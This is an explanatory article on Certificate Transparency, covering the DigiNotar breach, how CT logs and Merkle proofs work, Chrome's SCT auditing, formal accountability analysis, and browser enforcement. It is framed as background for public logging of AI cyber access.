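# Certificate Transparency and the Case for Public Logs of AI Cyber Access

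## What does a certificate authority do, and why was a public record needed?

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public, append-only logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue these certificates, record them in the logs for anyone to inspect. Engineers at Google proposed the system in 2011, after an intruder at a Dutch certificate authority made false certificates for Google and dozens of other sites, and someone used one to spy on internet users in Iran. The logs do not stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to do so in secret. A similar problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers decide in private who may use cyber capabilities that they withhold from the public.

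### What stands behind the padlock

A padlock beside a web address means that the browser has encrypted the connection and checked who is at the other end. Encryption without that check would give little protection, because anyone who controls part of the network between a customer and a bank, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless router, could impersonate the bank. They could set up an encrypted connection with the customer and pass the traffic on to the bank while reading all of it. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack, and certificates exist to prevent it.

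Every site with a padlock has a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to every visitor. The site uses the private key to produce signatures that nobody else can forge and anyone can check with the public key. A certificate is a file, signed by a certificate authority (CA), stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as example.com. When a browser connects, it receives this file, compares the name with the address it wanted, and makes the site prove that it holds the matching private key. An impostor can copy the certificate but cannot give this proof without the private key. The CA does not vouch for the site's honesty, so a fraudulent shop that controls its own domain can get a valid certificate.

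Before signing, the CA has to check whether the applicant controls the domain name. For most certificates it uses a simple test, such as sending a code to an administrative e-mail address at the domain and signing if the code comes back. This can go wrong without any break-in. In January 2015 a Finnish man registered the username "hostmaster" at Microsoft's Finnish e-mail service, live.fi, and used that address to obtain a certificate for live.fi.

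The browser also has to check whether to trust the CA's signature, which it does by following a chain of signatures up to the CA's root key. A CA usually signs website certificates with an intermediate key, and a second certificate, signed with the root key, vouches for that intermediate key. No higher signature vouches for the root, so the browser accepts it because it is in the root store, the list of CAs that a browser or operating system trusts by default. Makers such as Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple each run a root program, the team and rules that decide which CAs enter and leave the list.

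With few exceptions, any CA on that list can sign for any name. Ben Laurie, a Google engineer and one of the inventors of CT, put the number of such organisations at several hundred (Laurie, in *Certificate Transparency*). Buying a certificate from the most careful CA therefore does not protect a bank from carelessness by the others, because an attacker can go to any of them for a certificate in the bank's name. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I*, an essay on the internet security blog Educated Guesswork, describes each CA as a single point of failure for the whole web. If, for illustration, a hundred CAs each had an independent one per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one such failure that year would be about 63 per cent.

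### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It sold ordinary website certificates and also issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services and for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report from the security company Fox-IT, gives the fullest account of DigiNotar's collapse and reconstructs the break-in from some 400 disk images.

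An intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. Prins (2011) noted in an interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that the software on these servers was out of date. The servers that issued certificates were in a physically well-guarded room, on a part of the network with no direct route to the internet. But the firewall allowed many exceptions, and the intruder reached them on 1 July by tunnelling through one machine after another. All the certificate servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one weak administrator password gave access to all of them.

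The intruder needed more than control of the servers to make a certificate, because DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware module and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. But some of the keys stayed active all the time, because the system used them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates. The intruder could therefore have the module sign certificates, much as DigiNotar's own staff did, without stealing a key. The first attempts came on 2 July and the first success on 10 July. One script the intruder left behind contained two lists of 113 signing requests and a slogan that had also turned up after a break-in connected with another CA, Comodo, that March.

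Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 531 false certificates. The names on them included Google, Skype, Facebook, Twitter, the anonymity network Tor, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and Mossad. The true total is unknown because DigiNotar's software wrote its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. They had log entries for 198 of the 531 but never found the certificates.

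DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when a routine test that had been broken started working again and showed certificates that were missing from the company's records. Staff revoked those they could find, and the company hired a security firm. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident, which the public still didn't know about. One certificate they had missed was valid for every subdomain of google.com, including Gmail's, and DigiNotar had no proper record of issuing it.

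From 4 August, attackers used that certificate on a mass scale. They probably planted false entries in the directories that translate web names into network addresses, so that people who typed Google's address reached an impostor's server and still saw a padlock. Many browsers check with the issuing CA whether a certificate is still good. The recorded queries came from 298,140 different internet addresses, a very rough guide to the number of people, and about 95 per cent of the requests came from Iran. DigiNotar's server returned "good" more than 650,000 times because that was its standard reply for unknown serial numbers. The attackers could probably read victims' mail, capture their passwords and use the mailboxes to reset passwords at other services. Several traces pointed to an intruder in Iran, but the investigators did not publish an identity.

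The fraud came to light because Google's browser, Chrome, contained an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran, whose browser had blocked the page, posted the warning on a Google support forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. Within a week the Dutch government and most browser makers had stopped trusting the company, and on 20 September a court declared it bankrupt. Laurie recounts that for a time the Dutch could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or purchase electricity on the international market, because a government system depended on one of DigiNotar's roots.

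A site owner without a browser of its own would have had almost no way to discover a fraudulent certificate. Issuance involves only the CA and the applicant, so if the applicant is an impostor, the real owner is not told. The impostor then shows the certificate only to the victims, whose traffic need never reach the real site. An owner could in principle have asked every CA in the world what it had issued in the owner's name, but DigiNotar could not have answered correctly even if it had wanted to.

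### What the auditors had certified

PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified on 1 November 2010 that DigiNotar's management system met the European standards for issuing certificates. The certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits, so it was in force throughout the break-in.

Two Dutch ministries commissioned the consultancy Logica to examine how such oversight worked. *Evaluatie PKI* (IJzinga and Vlug, 2012) found that auditors assessed whether a CA had the right management processes, but looked at its actual computers only in spot checks. The CA hired the auditors itself, under contracts that kept what they learned confidential. They recorded departures from the standards, but in practice no CA lost its certificate of conformity as a result, and in some cases an important system component went several years before anyone configured it correctly. The regulator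 acted only on signs of trouble, and nobody had arranged the continuous monitoring that might have produced such signs.

These findings concern the two schemes under government supervision, for public services and for legally binding signatures. The false certificates were ordinary commercial ones, which only the browser makers oversaw. Still, the PricewaterhouseCoopers audit certificate also covered a premium class of website certificate, and Mozilla had it on file as DigiNotar's current audit, so the auditing of commercial certificates probably had much the same weakness. In its *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2012), the Dutch interior ministry told parliament that government bodies had relied heavily on the audit reports. It promised that future audits would examine the actual state of a CA's systems more closely.

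On Mozilla's public policy list, Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting the firm's audits, and suggested that CAs should have to disclose the full audit documents instead of a one-page statement. A participant who had been an auditor replied that outsiders would never be able to judge such documents. He added that auditors assess degrees of risk, whereas a browser either trusts a CA or does not.

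A tougher audit would quite likely have caught the weak password and the unpatched servers, and that is worth having. But an audit checks a CA's controls only at intervals, and a false certificate takes moments to make. Even a rigorous auditor reading a CA's records cannot reliably tell a false certificate from a genuine one, because the people who know whether Google asked for a certificate work at Google. Domain owners needed a way to see each new certificate issued for their domains.

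### Detection by publication

On 22 November 2011, less than three months after the forum post, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed a public record of certificates. The goal was to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the owner's knowledge. CAs would go on issuing certificates as before, but every certificate would also go into a public log, and browsers would eventually require proof of this before connecting. Domain owners, or services acting for them, would check the logs for certificates they had not requested. Laurie and Langley acknowledged a debt to conversations with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about its Sovereign Keys project.

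Under this scheme, if a dishonest or hacked CA keeps a false certificate out of the logs, browsers reject it. If the CA logs the certificate, browsers accept it, but the domain's real owner can see it and have it revoked. The CA could avoid both outcomes by finding a log operator willing to supply a false proof that the certificate was logged, and Laurie and Langley conceded that users would then go unprotected for a while. They expected outsiders to discover the deception, because the logs' mathematical structure would let outsiders check them, and the false proof would then be evidence against the log.

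Certificate Transparency was deliberately not designed to prevent mis-issuance, the issuing of a certificate that breaks the rules, above all one that the owner never authorised. Laurie thought the CAs deserved part of the blame for their breaches, but he also held that nobody yet knew how to build a system that no attacker could enter. Educated Guesswork gives a reason that would apply even to a CA with perfect security. Somebody has to decide who owns a name, and outsiders cannot directly verify that decision. Cryptographic keys could settle ownership instead, but then an owner who lost the keys would lose the name for good. Allowing a CA to help that owner means giving it discretion that it could also abuse.

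Google had looked at other remedies, and Laurie explains why it passed them over:

- **Pinning.** A site tells browsers in advance which keys or CAs to accept, as Chrome did for Google. If the site loses its key, visitors cannot reach it until the pin expires, and a pin that expires quickly gives little protection.
- **Notaries.** Independent servers scan the web and report whether they have seen a certificate before. An unfamiliar certificate may only mean that the site has just renewed its old one, and the extra query slows every connection.
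- **Records in the domain name system.** An owner can publish there which CAs may issue for a name. A CA under an attacker's control would not bother to look. Browsers could check such records themselves, but this would mean relying on domain registries and registrars, whose security record Laurie rated below that of the CAs.

Logging can expose a false certificate, but people may be harmed before anyone reacts. In the DigiNotar attack, the intruder made the Google certificate on 10 July, and the mass interception began on 4 August. If browsers had required logging that summer, Google could have spotted the certificate more than three weeks before most of the victims encountered it. A cleverer attacker would have logged it at the last moment, and some people would have had their mail intercepted before Google reacted. Even then, the attack would probably have lasted hours or days, rather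 than the more than three weeks it actually ran. This protection depends on site owners checking the logs. Google would, but Educated Guesswork warns that mis-issuance for smaller sites could easily go unnoticed, since their operators may not know every certificate they have requested. Smaller sites still benefit indirectly, because once anyone catches a CA issuing one false certificate, investigators can check everything else it has logged. The DigiNotar investigators had no such record and could not vouch even for certificates that appeared to predate the break-in.

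The proposal became a standard in about a year and a half. Its inventors, with Emilia Kasper, also of Google, submitted a first draft in September 2012 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards (Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2012), in *Certificate Transparency*). The April 2013 draft, under the same title, stated the intent that browsers would eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would force CAs to log every certificate they issued (Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013)). Google had started its first log that March, and in June 2013 the IETF published the specification as RFC 6962, with experimental status.

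## How does a Certificate Transparency log work, and how is a dishonest log caught?

A browser that requires certificates to be logged has to decide in a fraction of a second, often on a phone, whether a certificate is in a log far too big to download. In CT, the browser therefore checks only a short signed statement from the log, and other people check later whether the statement was true. Most of the system's weak points come from dividing the work this way.

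### From precertificate to padlock

Suppose the owner of example.com asks a CA for a certificate. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, as it did before Certificate Transparency. But browsers now also check for a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a log's signed promise to add the certificate. The most convenient place for the SCT is inside the certificate, because then the website's operator needs no new software. The CA's signature covers everything in the certificate, so the CA needs the SCT before it signs, but a log cannot issue an SCT for a certificate it has not received.

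The CA gets round this by first making a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus an extra field, the "poison extension", that makes browsers reject it. The CA signs the precertificate and sends it to several logs. In the 2013 specification, Laurie and colleagues treat that signature as binding, so a CA that signs a precertificate without the owner's authority has mis-issued even if it never makes the usable certificate. Otherwise a CA could excuse an unauthorised precertificate found in a log by saying it had decided not to issue the certificate.

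Each log verifies that a certificate's chain of signatures leads to a root on the log's published list, which keeps out spam and ties the entry to a CA. The log must also store the whole chain, so that a CA cannot avoid blame by submitting only part of it. The log cannot check whether the owner of example.com wanted the certificate. If the chain passes this check against the root list, the log returns an SCT containing the log's identity, the time in milliseconds, and a signature over the time and the contents of the planned certificate.

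The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, then signs and delivers it. When someone visits the site, the browser extracts the SCTs, reconstructs what the logs signed, and checks the signatures with the logs' public keys, which the browser maker supplies. It rejects an SCT dated in the future and requires SCTs from at least two logs that its maker has approved. Most SCTs arrive inside the certificate, but a server can also send them separately while setting up the connection, and the browser does not contact a log in either case.

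An SCT shows that a log received the certificate and promised to add it within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours. The operator can keep that promise even if it publishes nothing until the next day. The second part of Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains why the designers accepted this delay. If certificates had to wait for a daily batch and its proofs, applicants would wait 12 hours on average, whereas CAs normally issue certificates in seconds. A site whose certificate had expired would stay broken until the new one was issued.

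A log can issue an SCT before it adds the certificate, so a false certificate can be in use for up to a day before anyone could find it in an honest log. A dishonest log is worse because it may never add the certificate, and the SCT looks the same either way. Educated Guesswork concludes that replacing proof that a certificate was logged with a promise to log it turned a system that anyone could verify into one in which browsers largely trust the logs, with some double-checking afterwards.

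### Eight certificates in a tree

The double-checking depends on a structure that lets a log's operator prove facts about its contents without sending them. The structure uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash, 32 bytes long in CT. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

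A Certificate Transparency log arranges hashes of its certificates in a Merkle tree. If a log has eight certificates, for example, it hashes each one to get A to H. It then joins A and B and hashes the result to get AB, does the same with the other pairs, and repeats this with the new hashes until only one, the root, is left.

```
                     root
                /            \
           ABCD                EFGH
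          /    \              /    \
        AB      CD          EF      GH
       /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
      A    B  C    D      E    F  G    H
```

Changing one certificate changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root. The log signs the root, the number of entries and the time. This small record, called the signed tree head, commits the operator to the exact content and order of the whole log.

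Now suppose a reader has the third certificate and a signed tree head, and wants to know whether the certificate is in the tree. The log sends three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The reader hashes the certificate to get C, and then works upwards:

1. C joined with D gives CD.
2. AB joined with CD gives ABCD.
3. ABCD joined with EFGH gives the root.

If the result equals the root in the signed tree head, the certificate is in the tree, and the reader has not needed to see the other seven. To fake this inclusion proof for a missing certificate, an operator would have to find different inputs that led to the same root, which the hash function makes infeasible. (The log also puts a different byte in front of certificates and of joined pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as a certificate.)

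A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the reader saved the signed root, ABCD, when the log held four certificates. The log now holds eight, and it sends the reader a single hash, EFGH. The reader joins ABCD with EFGH, hashes them and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had removed or altered any of the first four certificates, the new tree would have a different hash where ABCD should be, and the comparison would fail.

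One hash is enough here because the old log fills half of the new tree. Other cases can need more. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, a log that grows from three entries to seven needs four hashes. For a log of *n* entries, the number of hashes in a consistency proof is at most log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one.

Inclusion proofs stay small too, because doubling the log adds only one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A billion is about 2³⁰, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Educated Guesswork uses a rough figure of a kilobyte per certificate. At that size, the certificates themselves would fill about a terabyte.

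An inclusion proof is useful only to someone who already has the certificate. The owner of example.com also needs to know about certificates for that name that they have never seen, and inclusion proofs cannot show that a log contains no others. Someone therefore has to read every entry. Monitors are the people or services that do this, looking for certificates that should not exist. A monitor downloads the new entries, rebuilds the tree, checks that its root matches the signed one, and repeats the process when the next tree head appears. If a log withholds the entries behind a tree head for long, the monitor should treat that as misbehaviour in itself.

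### Omission and split views

A log operator cannot forge a CA's signature, but it can help a dishonest or hacked CA hide a certificate. It can leave the certificate out of the log or show different trees to different readers.

In an omission, the operator signs an SCT for the false certificate but never adds the certificate to the tree. The victim's browser accepts the SCT, while the owner of example.com reads the log and finds nothing wrong. Every proof the log gives out is valid because the published tree does contain the entries it shows. Anyone who has the SCT can expose the omission by requesting an inclusion proof after the merge delay, because the operator cannot supply one. However, the SCT is inside a certificate that the attacker shows only to victims.

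In a split view, the operator keeps two trees, one with the false certificate and one without, and signs tree heads for both. It shows the first tree to anyone checking on the victim's behalf and the second to the site's monitor. Each can confirm that the tree they see only grows, but neither can tell that another exists. If the checker and the monitor compare tree heads, the operator cannot produce a consistency proof that connects them, and its signatures show that it issued both.

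Anyone who holds the right pair of documents can therefore easily prove that a log cheated, but getting both documents to one party is hard.

Because browsers require SCTs from two separate operators, an attacker must corrupt a CA and two log operators to stay hidden, which is much harder than breaking into one weak CA. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) counted seven or eight approved log operators, depending on the browser. The attacker can choose which two to corrupt, so users can rely on the logs only if all the operators but one are honest, or at least refuse to collude. Adding operators makes the system more robust against breakdowns but gives an attacker more candidates to corrupt.

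### Why browsers do not ask the logs

The victim's browser has the incriminating SCT and could ask the log for an inclusion proof, but this would compromise the user's privacy. A browser that asks about the certificate of a clinic or a political party reveals to the log operator that someone at a particular internet address has just visited that site. Stark and Thompson (2020), two Chrome engineers, ruled out direct queries for this reason in their design document *Opt-in SCT Auditing*.

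Timing is also a problem, because a certificate that a CA issued an hour ago may legitimately be missing from the log. Educated Guesswork points out that an attacker with two colluding logs can always make a false certificate look that new. The browser would have to connect first and check later, so the check could expose the attack but not prevent it.

People have suggested several ways around the privacy problem. Laurie and colleagues suggested that browsers could request a batch of entries from around the same time, or go through an auditor they trusted. A proxy could hide the browser's address, but someone has to pay for it, and Heimberger notes in *SCT Auditing*, a slide deck from the network company Cloudflare, that users would have to trust the parties involved not to collude. Private information retrieval, a family of cryptographic techniques for looking up a record without revealing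 which one, would give stronger protection. According to Educated Guesswork, it would probably be expensive, and no log was known to offer it.

Alternatively, the website could fetch the proof and pass it on, since it already knows which site the visitor is on. Its operator would have to install an updated certificate a day or two after the first, or use an existing but never widely adopted channel for fresh information from CAs. Neither happened. Treitz and Künnemann found that none of Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave checks inclusion proofs.

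### Chrome's audits

Chrome instead uses SCT auditing, in which its users send a small sample of what they see to Google, which keeps its own record of what the logs contain. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that this auditing began in March 2021 and allowed Chrome to stop requiring that every certificate go into a log run by Google.

Chrome's SCT auditing at first covered only people who had opted to share extra security data. DeBlasio (2021), *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to extend it to everyone who had not switched off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. This was in place by October 2023. In a discussion that began with Wang (2022), *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team described three settings. With Safe Browsing off, Chrome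 audits nothing. With enhanced protection, it uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name for a small proportion of connections. Under the default setting, it tries to check whether the certificate is in the logs without telling Google which site the certificate belongs to.

By default, Chrome picks one SCT at random from the certificate and looks for it in a list of popular SCTs that Google has sent to the browser. If it isn't there, Chrome makes a k-anonymous lookup. It sends Google only a part of a hash that many logged certificates share, and Google returns the endings of the known hashes that match. Chrome does the final comparison itself. If it finds the entry, it sends nothing more. If the entry is missing and should be there, Chrome uploads the certificate, the SCTs and the site's name. Chrome excludes certificates from roots that a user or employer has installed, because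 the logging requirement does not apply to them.

Further details come from *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024), an exchange between an MIT doctoral student and two Chrome engineers. Chrome samples at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The list of popular SCTs holds 1,024 entries, and a browser on the default setting sends at most three full reports in its lifetime. Chris Thompson, one of the engineers, expected most users to make few or no audits.

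Ryan Lehmkuhl, the student, had found a flaw in the privacy analysis. The scheme hides a visit among all the certificates that share the partial hash, but most of those belong to sites that almost nobody visits. In one recent study, more than 95 per cent of page loads were for the million most popular domains, so only about two of the certificates are realistic candidates. DeBlasio conceded the oversight but still thought the loss of privacy was small, because lookups are rare and carry no account details, though they reveal the user's internet address.

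How likely are the audits to catch a false certificate? If each appearance independently has a probability *p* of triggering a report, the chance of at least one report in *n* appearances is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Times the false certificate appears | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Appearances here should mean mostly different browsers rather than page loads. In Stark and Thompson's design, Chrome randomly decides once per certificate whether to check it and remembers the decision, so a victim who opens the same mailbox fifty times adds roughly one chance of a check.

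In the DigiNotar attack, the false Google certificate produced queries from 298,140 internet addresses. If one in ten of those addresses had represented a separate browser with auditing on, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95 per cent. An attack aimed only at reading the mail of ten dissidents would have been very unlikely to be reported this way.

These figures also assume that the report gets through. Someone who can impersonate Google to a victim probably controls part of the victim's network, and so can block reports too. Thompson (2020), in *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports*, proposed saving failed reports and resending them, which would force an attacker to keep blocking them after the attack. Stark and Thompson accepted that a determined or lucky attacker could probably always evade the audits. For instance, an attacker could watch users for a while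 and avoid attacking those who seemed to be sending reports.

When DeBlasio announced the default version, the draft design for the lookup used a shortened hash of 12 bytes, enough to make accidental matches very rare. Tom Ritter replied on the same mailing list that an attacker who controls a log could still beat the lookup by making SCTs for a false certificate until one matched the shortened hash of a genuine entry. Chrome would then find what looked like a record of the false certificate. DeBlasio suspected that the team would end up with a longer hash.

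DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the audits were not effective against a targeted attack but worked well enough for spotting logs that misbehaved unintentionally. They had recently caught one such log, Sabre 2025h1, which issued SCTs but missed its deadline for adding the certificates. He thought the sampling rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude for the audits to become much more valuable, but the popularity problem rules that out under the present scheme.

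Lehmkuhl suggested two other ways to distribute Chrome's audits. Chrome could raise the rate to 1 in 2,500 for the least popular 5 per cent of visits, which would audit them about four times as often and increase the total number of audits by roughly 15 per cent. Or it could audit only popular sites, but far more often. Both changes would probably need private information retrieval, since more frequent lookups reveal more about users' browsing.

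Google also monitors logs itself, as well as using users' reports. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a monitor that regularly tests whether logs are available, include what they should and have consistent trees. Engineers aim to respond to an incident within 24 hours, and may retire the log. Together these checks make it risky for a log operator to cheat on a large scale. But they leave Google vouching for everyone else's logs, as Educated Guesswork observes. They also depend on Chrome, because Firefox and Safari do no SCT auditing. An audit would therefore not catch an attacker who showed a false certificate only to users of those two browsers.

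### What gossip would add

SCT auditing works best against omission. It may miss a split view if the operator includes the false certificate in the tree it shows Google but not in the one it shows the owner's monitor. Chrome's lookup then succeeds because Google has a record of the certificate, and the owner still doesn't know the certificate exists.

Laurie and colleagues originally proposed a remedy called gossip, in which everyone who used a log would exchange signed tree heads, so that someone would eventually see two conflicting ones. A tree head is only about 100 bytes and does not name a website, so it is much easier to share than a certificate. But the specification left the method of exchange to a later document, and the IETF eventually abandoned its attempt to describe one. Browsers have no ordinary way to find and talk to one another, and they do not collect tree heads, so they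 would have little to share. Educated Guesswork reports that its author knew of no browser that had implemented gossip.

Monitors are better placed to compare tree heads because they are relatively few, run on permanent servers, and already collect tree heads routinely. If Google's monitor compares tree heads with the others, a log operator has to show them all the same tree to avoid detection. The domain owner can then find the false certificate if it is in that tree, and an audit can expose the omission if it is not.

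### A formal test of who is to blame

Treitz and Künnemann examine what these arrangements guarantee if CAs, logs and monitors may all be dishonest. Their standard is accountability, which requires the system to identify every party that helped cause a violation by breaking the rules, and never to blame a party that followed them. If the system blames nobody, no violation should have occurred. The violation that matters most here is a browser accepting a certificate whose contents the CA never properly checked. The definition doesn't cover what happens to the culprit afterwards.

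A 2024 analysis by Wrótniak and colleagues, which Treitz and Künnemann discuss, found CT accountable in the weaker sense that a valid false certificate can always be traced to a CA that either signed it or let itself be compromised. But the analysis found the same true of the ordinary certificate system without logs. This kind of accountability helps only if the certificate reaches somebody who knows it is false.

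They wrote CT as a set of rules for Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exists within the model. The attacker in the model can read, block, alter and invent network messages and take over CAs, logs and monitors, but it cannot break the cryptography. Each certificate carries SCTs from two different logs. The model assumes that Merkle proofs work and that an honest public database lists the intermediate CAs that each root CA has disclosed. When an intermediate CA's key signs a false certificate, the intermediate is responsible if the database lists it, and otherwise the root CA is.

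Analysis with the Tamarin prover found an attack on CT without audits or gossip. A corrupt CA issues a false certificate, corrupt logs supply the SCTs, and a browser accepts it. An honest monitor that knows exactly which certificates the domain owner has authorised then checks a log that should contain the false certificate, but the log hides the entry. The monitor can't prove who is responsible for the violation, because it has no certificate to show against the CA and no SCT to show against the log.

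Treitz and Künnemann then proved what it takes to close the gap:

| Arrangement | Who must be honest for the system to identify a guilty CA | Can it identify a log that hides entries? |
|---|---|---|
| CT alone | The monitor and the logs | No |
| CT with SCT auditing | The monitor that receives the reports | Yes, if that monitor is honest |
| CT with gossip | The monitor and the logs | Yes, if the monitor is honest |

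With auditing, the log doesn't have to be honest, because the browser supplies the certificate, signed by the CA. The monitor can use that certificate as evidence against the CA, and the SCTs that come with it as evidence against the log.

Gossip is not enough because a tree head contains no certificate. In the attack found with Tamarin, a log gives the browser a tree head and a valid proof that some certificate is included, then shows the monitor a different tree without that certificate. The monitor notices the conflict and correctly blames the log. But it cannot tell whether the missing certificate was false, since the operator could have done the same with a legitimate one. Gossip can therefore expose a dishonest log without showing whether anyone impersonated a website, or which CA helped.

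The favourable result for auditing covers only certificates that a browser submits for audit, which in Chrome is a tiny sample. (Treitz and Künnemann call Chrome's auditing opt-in, which overlooks the default lookups, but their theorem applies to each audited certificate separately and does not depend on how many there are.) The result also requires the monitor to know which certificates the owner authorised. A bank that watches for its own name knows this, and Google knows it for its own sites but would have to ask the owners of most others. This may be less of a problem in practice, because a certificate with valid SCTs that appears in no log is suspicious enough for somebody to ask the owner.

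The proofs about identifying dishonest logs, for both auditing and gossip, also assume that the browsers supplying tree heads have checked inclusion proofs against them. No major browser does this today. Google can notice an SCT with no matching log entry, as it did with Sabre, but this check is simpler than the one in the model.

Finally, the monitor has to act on the reports it receives. If it sees the false certificate and keeps quiet, outsiders cannot tell whether the report ever arrived. Treitz and Künnemann tried having the monitor give the browser a signed receipt. If the owner later discovers the false certificate in use and obtains the receipt, the monitor cannot deny that it received the report. In their model, receipts make it possible to hold CAs, logs and monitors to account even if all three are corrupt. They present this as a demonstration that it can be done, not as a worked-out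 proposal.

### Newer logs, and certificates that carry their own proof

A newer kind of log removes most of the merge delay. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* announces one such design, which collects submissions for a second at a time, adds them to the tree and only then returns the SCTs. A submitter waits about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most. The log publishes its tree as ordinary static files, so engineers call the format static.

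If the operator is honest, a false certificate can no longer be used for a day before it appears in the log. A dishonest operator can still sign an SCT and never publish the entry, but the SCT now includes the certificate's position in the log. The Sunlight specification notes that an auditor can use this number to fetch the entry directly. If a different certificate is at that position, the log's signed SCT contradicts its signed tree head, and the auditor can prove this with a few hundred bytes of hashes. With the older format, an auditor has to read the whole tree to show that a certificate is missing. Heimberger adds that lookup by number suits private information retrieval, so the change might eventually help browsers check inclusion without revealing which sites they visit.

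The static format is quickly replacing the old one. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* set out a trial phase, starting with Chrome 134, in which each certificate still needed at least one SCT from an older log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion: removal of one-6962-log requirement*, proposed dropping that requirement and calculated that CAs could rely on the change in all copies of Chrome no earlier than mid-March 2026. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static logs as operating.

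Merkle Tree Certificates, a design from engineers at Google, Cloudflare and elsewhere, would replace the promise to log a certificate with proof that it has been logged. A CA would add a certificate to a log before issuing it, and the certificate would carry its own inclusion proof for the browser to check. Browsers would reject a certificate that was missing from the tree, so an attacker would gain nothing by leaving it out. Split views would still be possible, so the design relies on independent parties to co-sign the tree and give browsers some assurance that everyone else sees the same one. Google and Cloudflare announced an experiment with the format in late 2025. The browser policies that Treitz and Künnemann examined all referred to the 2013 version of CT.

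## How did Chrome and Apple make public logging a condition of trust?

Until June 2026, most CAs could leave a certificate out of the public logs without breaking Chrome's rules, but the certificate would not work in Chrome. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* does not treat a certificate issued without enough SCTs as mis-issued, but visitors see a full-page warning instead of the website. On Apple's devices, the connection fails, which can also break apps, according to the policy text posted by Wilson (2021) in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*.

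A website owner whose new certificate produces an error page will demand a replacement or switch to another CA, so a CA that refuses to log can sell almost no certificates. Ristić (2021) pointed out in *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge After Apple's Update* that Chrome's share of the browser market was enough to make logging effectively compulsory for public websites.

### From a lost green bar to a blocked page

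Google began with a mild penalty. From January 2015, Chrome required logging for extended-validation certificates, which a CA issues after checking an organisation's legal identity as well as its control of the domain. Browsers at the time showed a green bar for sites with these certificates. If a certificate was not properly logged, Chrome still loaded the site but did not show the green bar.

In October 2016 Google told the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, that it would extend the requirement to every new certificate a year later. Sleevi (2016), in *Announcement*, repeated this on a public mailing list, where CAs asked what it would mean for their customers. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign said some customers could do without the green bar, but it was much more serious for Chrome to distrust the certificate. Bruce Morton of Entrust, another CA, asked whether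 CAs could still issue unlogged certificates. Sleevi confirmed that they could, but Chrome would not trust such certificates by default. Google had already imposed a special logging requirement on one CA, Symantec.

Google invited objections, and in April 2017 it moved the deadline back six months. Sleevi (2017) explained in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* that other browser makers were developing their own support, log operators had concerns to resolve, and businesses needed ways to manage the change on their own networks. Google had also held a two-day meeting with 55 people from groups including CAs, log operators, browser makers and universities.

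The final notice went to all CAs in a shared industry database in February 2018. When O'Brien (2018) published it in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, Beattie replied that GlobalSign had just found a fault in its certificates. Its software sometimes listed domain names in a different order in the precertificate and the final certificate. The log had signed one order and the browser would reconstruct the other, so the SCT was invalid. GlobalSign had time to fix this before Chrome started rejecting certificates.

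Chrome's rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018, so older ones kept working until they expired. Enforcement began on 24 July with Chrome 68, on desktop computers first. The rule also applied to a US government root, because common operating systems trusted it by default. In a notice headed *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, the government told agencies to turn off the check for affected internal sites on their own machines, but it couldn't change how Chrome behaved on other people's computers.

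Apple had required logging only for extended-validation certificates, but it extended the requirement to all certificates issued from 15 October 2018. DigiCert (2018) noted that Apple took its first list of trusted logs from Chrome's. Ristić observed that Apple's check covered apps and software libraries on its devices as well as web browsing.

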